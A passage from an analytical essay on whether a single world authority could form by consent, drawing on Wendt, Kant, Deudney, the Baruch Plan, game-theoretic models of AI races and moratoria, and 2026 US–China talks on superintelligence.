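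Voluntary union does not guarantee peace afterwards. The American states joined without settling whether they could leave, and when eleven of them tried, the resulting civil war killed more than 600,000 people.

### Is a world state coming anyway?

In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), Alexander Wendt argues that a world state will form even without an outside enemy, for two reasons. Weapons become more destructive, which makes small independent units less able to protect their people. People and states also struggle until others recognise them as equals. A world empire would be unstable because its subjects would keep struggling for this recognition. Wendt expects the world to pass through a society of states, a wider world society and a system of collective security before reaching a state with a monopoly on legitimate violence. He guessed that this might take one or two centuries.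 National armies could survive if they answered to a common authority.

Vaughn Shannon replied in 2005 that this leaves out human choice. Wendt had become famous for arguing that anarchy is what states make of it. If so, states can also decide to keep anarchy, or make it more peaceful, and no final outcome is inevitable. Wendt answered that people can choose among many paths even if all the paths lead to the same place. Shannon's argument is stronger, because showing that a force pushes in one direction does not show that nothing will stop it. Even if Wendt's theory were right, it would be little comfort to anyone worried about the transition, because he counts war among the ways states learn, and that might include a nuclear war.

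Immanuel Kant wanted lasting peace but feared a world state. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He proposed a league of free states instead. A government that shares his fear has a reason to reject a singleton even if it would form peacefully. Better communications and AI have weakened his argument about territory, but they also make despotism easier to maintain.

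Daniel Deudney looks for a position between anarchy and a world state in *Bounding Power* (2007). He argues that people are unsafe both when nothing restrains their neighbours and when nothing restrains their rulers. Republics address both dangers by dividing power so that each part can check the others. His main model is the American union before the Civil War, in which the states kept their own militias and the central government was weak. He would apply the same idea to nuclear weapons, through mutual limits that make them harder to use quickly and keep any one person from controlling them.

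Deudney's union might be easier to join than a world state because members would keep some power to resist. But that power makes it doubtful that the union would be a singleton. The American union he uses as an example also ended in civil war.

### Shared values and shared disasters

Bostrom's route to a singleton through shared values avoids much of the commitment problem. A state has little to fear from a stronger one that wants the same things, and no reason to break an agreement that gives it what it wants. But the states would have to agree on who should rule as well as how people should live, because two governments that both want a democratic world republic can still fight over which of them should lead it.

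A self-enforcing moral code, the other unusual route in his note, does not require everyone to agree from the start. Suppose a country loses 10 units of benefit by following the code, and preferential treatment from other followers is worth 50 units multiplied by the share of the world that already follows it. A country gains by joining once that share passes 20%, and each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest. Below 20%, the founders lose by following the code, so they need some other reason to begin. The code would also have to cover disarmament, where one secret violator can do far more harm than one dishonest trading partner.

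The Baruch Plan is a fair test of Bostrom's suggestion that a catastrophe could increase support for a singleton, because it followed the deadliest war in history and the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Zaidi and Dafoe think officials took such radical proposals seriously because of the war and the shock of the new weapon. But much of the support was weak or short-lived, and the United States and the Soviet Union drew opposite lessons from the war about whom to trust. Bostrom adds that if the drawbacks of creating a singleton would outweigh the benefits, "enlightened resistance" might make one less likely to form.

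### The holdout problem

A singleton formed by consent would need the agreement of every state able to threaten it. Nine states now have nuclear weapons. If each agreed independently with probability 0.9, the chance that all nine would agree is

$$0.9^9 \approx 0.39$$

For an even chance of success, each would have to be about 93% likely to agree. If all 193 members of the United Nations had to consent and each was 99% likely to do so, the chance of unanimity would be only 14%.

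Governments do not decide independently. If the other seven nuclear states followed the United States and China, and those two always agreed, the chance that all nine would consent could be as high as 90%. Bargaining lowers the chance. If a world authority would bring each of the nine a gain of 10, the first eight to sign would gain 80 in total, and the last could demand almost that much for its signature. Each state therefore has a reason to wait until the others have signed.

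States could also change their minds before the authority was strong enough to stop them from leaving. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states had a 1% chance of leaving each year, the chance that all nine would still be members after ten years would be only about 40%. Even a state with a small arsenal, such as North Korea, could prevent a singleton on its own by refusing to join.

### Compelling the unwilling

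Many unions have formed without waiting for every member to consent. The first American constitution could be changed only with the approval of all thirteen states, but the second was to take effect once nine had ratified it. Rhode Island held out until 1790, when it joined by 34 votes to 32 after the US Senate had voted to cut off trade with it. In Switzerland, seven Catholic cantons formed their own alliance, and the other cantons defeated them in 1847 in a war that lasted less than a month and killed about a hundred people. The victors adopted a federal constitution the next year, although several cantons voted against it.

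Kant thought that people living without any law may compel one another to accept a common government. He thought that states may not compel one another in this way, because their citizens already live under laws. A modern argument for compulsion could draw on Robert Nozick, who argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a dominant group may stop independent people from enforcing their own rights in ways that endanger others, if it compensates them for what they lose. By analogy, a willing majority might be entitled to stop a holdout from building an AI that could kill everyone, but would owe the holdout compensation. This would justify restricting a dangerous activity, which is much less than taking away a country's independence.

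Consent means little unless the state could have refused. Rhode Island could have refused, but would have lost its trade, so its consent is doubtful but not meaningless. The defeated Swiss cantons could not refuse. A singleton could offer a free choice to a weak state that posed no threat to it, but could not leave an independent nuclear power outside. The last nuclear holdout would have to agree, or the others would have to coerce or conquer it. A union of eight nuclear states against one would be safer than a struggle between equals in that the holdout could not hope to win, though it could still destroy cities.

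Members would also want protection from each other after joining. A veto for each great power would protect them, but an authority that could not act against its strongest members would not be supreme. Majority rule would make the authority supreme but would leave a minority with only the majority's promise of good treatment. Baruch and Gromyko argued about a version of this choice in 1946.

### Joint AI projects

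Several proposals for advanced AI resemble the Baruch Plan. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would ban everyone else from developing it, enforce the ban, and share the benefits among themselves. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti and others, recommends preventing superintelligence for 20 years while countries build international institutions, including a joint laboratory.

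Baruch wanted his Authority to be the world leader in atomic knowledge so that it could recognise misuse. A joint AI laboratory would need to lead for the same reason, but its lead could give it far more power. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating, whereas the strategic value of AI has no obvious limit. If a decisive advantage is possible, the only laboratory allowed to pursue it might become a singleton, whether or not its members intended it. The members would therefore have to agree on who controls the laboratory before they knew what it could do.

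AI would also be harder to bring under common ownership than uranium was. States controlled the early nuclear programmes, while private companies now lead in AI and sell it around the world. Governments had also seen what an atomic bomb does to a city before they debated the Baruch Plan.

### Agreeing not to race

Countries could instead agree that nobody will build superintelligence, or that nobody will rush. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that such an agreement would serve each country's interests. They start from two assumptions made by people who favour a race: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. On those assumptions, racing invites an attack from frightened rivals, raises the risk that someone loses control of the AI, and could end democracy even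 in the country that wins.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to race if the other races. They illustrate this with the following payoffs to one country:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country cooperates | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

If a country thinks its rival will cooperate with probability $q$, cooperating is worth $10q$ and racing is worth $2q + (1-q)$, or $1+q$. Cooperating is better when $q$ is above one in nine, so with these payoffs a country needs very little trust in its rival. This supports the claim that inspections would not have to be perfect.

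But the answer depends heavily on the assumed payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the country would need more than 50% confidence. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, it would race whatever it expected its rival to do, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. The choice therefore depends mainly on whether a government believes it could win alone and enjoy the result. Supporters of a race usually believe this, and would have to be persuaded otherwise by the dangers Katzke and Futerman describe.

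Their example shows how a frightened government might reason. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad. So it goes ahead. If an agreement with inspections cut the 20% to 5%, by the same reasoning it should stop.

Katzke and Futerman think that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI, mainly because it would need the largest data centres. They accept that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could change this. The distinction is also harder to draw because companies now build their most capable systems as general-purpose products.

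Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show when each kind of game applies. Reaching AGI first is worth $A$ and coming second is worth $B$. If either country accelerates, both suffer an expected cost $c$ from disasters. A country that stays careful while its rival accelerates has a chance $x$ of coming first, which is below one half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

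$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c$$

and a coordination game, much like the trust dilemma, if the inequality is reversed. With $A = 100$, $B = 20$ and $x = 0.25$, the left side is 20, so mutual restraint is stable only if accelerating would cost each country more than 20. Even then, each will accelerate if it expects the other to.

They also consider a race over many rounds, with a chance $p$ in each round that AGI does not arrive. In the simplest version, each country picks one policy and keeps to it. Cooperation can then survive even a prisoner's dilemma if careful development earns enough before AGI arrives. If $c$ were 10 in the example, a careful country would have to earn at least 1.1 more per round than one that accelerated alone when $p$ is 0.9, and at least 10 more when $p$ is 0.5. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. It is also unclear why careful development would earn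 more, since AI companies expect to profit by moving fast. Each country could threaten to race forever if the other cheats, but this could help only if each could detect cheating.

The first game in the RAND paper ends in mutual sabotage. The paper's later additions mostly make cooperation harder, but the accumulated risk of catastrophe could make it possible.

### The moratorium model

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can each race or pause. Racing makes a country faster but brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. The result depends on the gap between the countries, the size of the winner's advantage ($W$, from 0 to 1), technological uncertainty ($\sigma$) and how bad losing control would be ($C$), on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. The model produces four strategic worlds.

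| World | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects |
| Subversion | The country ahead pauses and the one behind races |
| Preemption | Both race |

If its rival pauses, a country also prefers to pause when

$$C \ge \frac{W}{0.15}\left(1-e^{-0.15/\sigma}\right)P - 1$$

where $P$ is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. Take two equal countries, so that $P$ is 0.5, with $W = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. They both race if $C$ is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in the Trust world, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. Raising $\sigma$ to 0.2 lowers the first threshold to about 0.8, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the race. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 has nearly the same effect.

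When one country has a clear lead, the problem is getting the other to pause. If the country ahead has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it pauses whatever the other does once $C$ passes about 1.4. The country behind keeps racing until $C$ reaches about 3.6, because racing is its best hope of catching up. An agreement would therefore have to make pausing worthwhile for the country behind, for example by offering it a share of the benefits.

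Roussel and colleagues think that people are coming to see losing control of AI as more harmful than they used to, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite expert statements, American polls and a declaration about AI risks that 28 countries signed at a British summit in 2023. These sources are better evidence of what researchers and the public think than of what the leaders of the United States and China think.

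Pausing in the model also does not guarantee peace. When both countries pause, one of them still eventually wins, though more safely, and if $W$ is 1 the loser gets nothing. The model covers how carefully the two approach superintelligence but leaves out war, so it cannot be used to predict whether the country that expects to lose would attack.

### From restraint to a single authority

An agreement not to race leaves every country independent. If one cheats, the others can start racing again. A country that accepts a single authority gives up that protection, so it needs much more trust.

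In Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to a country. Suppose a permanent world authority would be worth 12 if it stayed fair, since nobody would ever have to worry about a race again, and 0 if a rival captured it. The country should then accept the authority only if it is more than 83% sure that the authority will stay fair, although it needed only 11% confidence to stop racing.

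The case for a consensual singleton is strongest if lesser agreements cannot last. An agreement not to race that has a 5% chance of collapsing each year has only about a 36% chance of lasting 20 years. If it is worth 10 when it lasts and 1 when it collapses into a race, its expected value is about 4.2. A 35% chance that the authority would stay fair is then enough to make the singleton the better choice. But mistrust is the most likely reason for lesser agreements to fail, and it would also make governments doubt that the authority would stay fair.

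A lasting ban on superintelligence might gradually create a singleton. Someone would have to inspect data centres everywhere and stop violators, including great powers. If members gave the inspectors enough power to do this without asking permission each time, the inspectors could end up with the supremacy that members had refused to give a world government. Members that foresaw this would probably keep enforcement in their own hands, which would make the ban easier to break.

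### Talks between the United States and China

Since their leaders' meeting in May 2026, the United States and China have agreed to more talks on AI, but not to limits on it. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, he told President Trump, by China's account, that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and prevent its misuse together (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, which would meet by November. They also agreed on a channel for incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence,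 according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The incident channel could keep a malfunction or a false alarm from being mistaken for an attack. The new name may also matter if it means both leaders now take superintelligence seriously. That would make them more willing to discuss limits, but Burdette and Demelash's analysis suggests it could also make them more likely to consider a preventive attack.

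Agreement on limits to AI still looks distant. On 19 November, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had taken opposite positions in public. Xi gives up little by calling for cooperation while China is behind, since a limit on the most advanced AI would bind the United States first. Trump's position resembles that of the American officials in 1946 who expected their nuclear monopoly to last.
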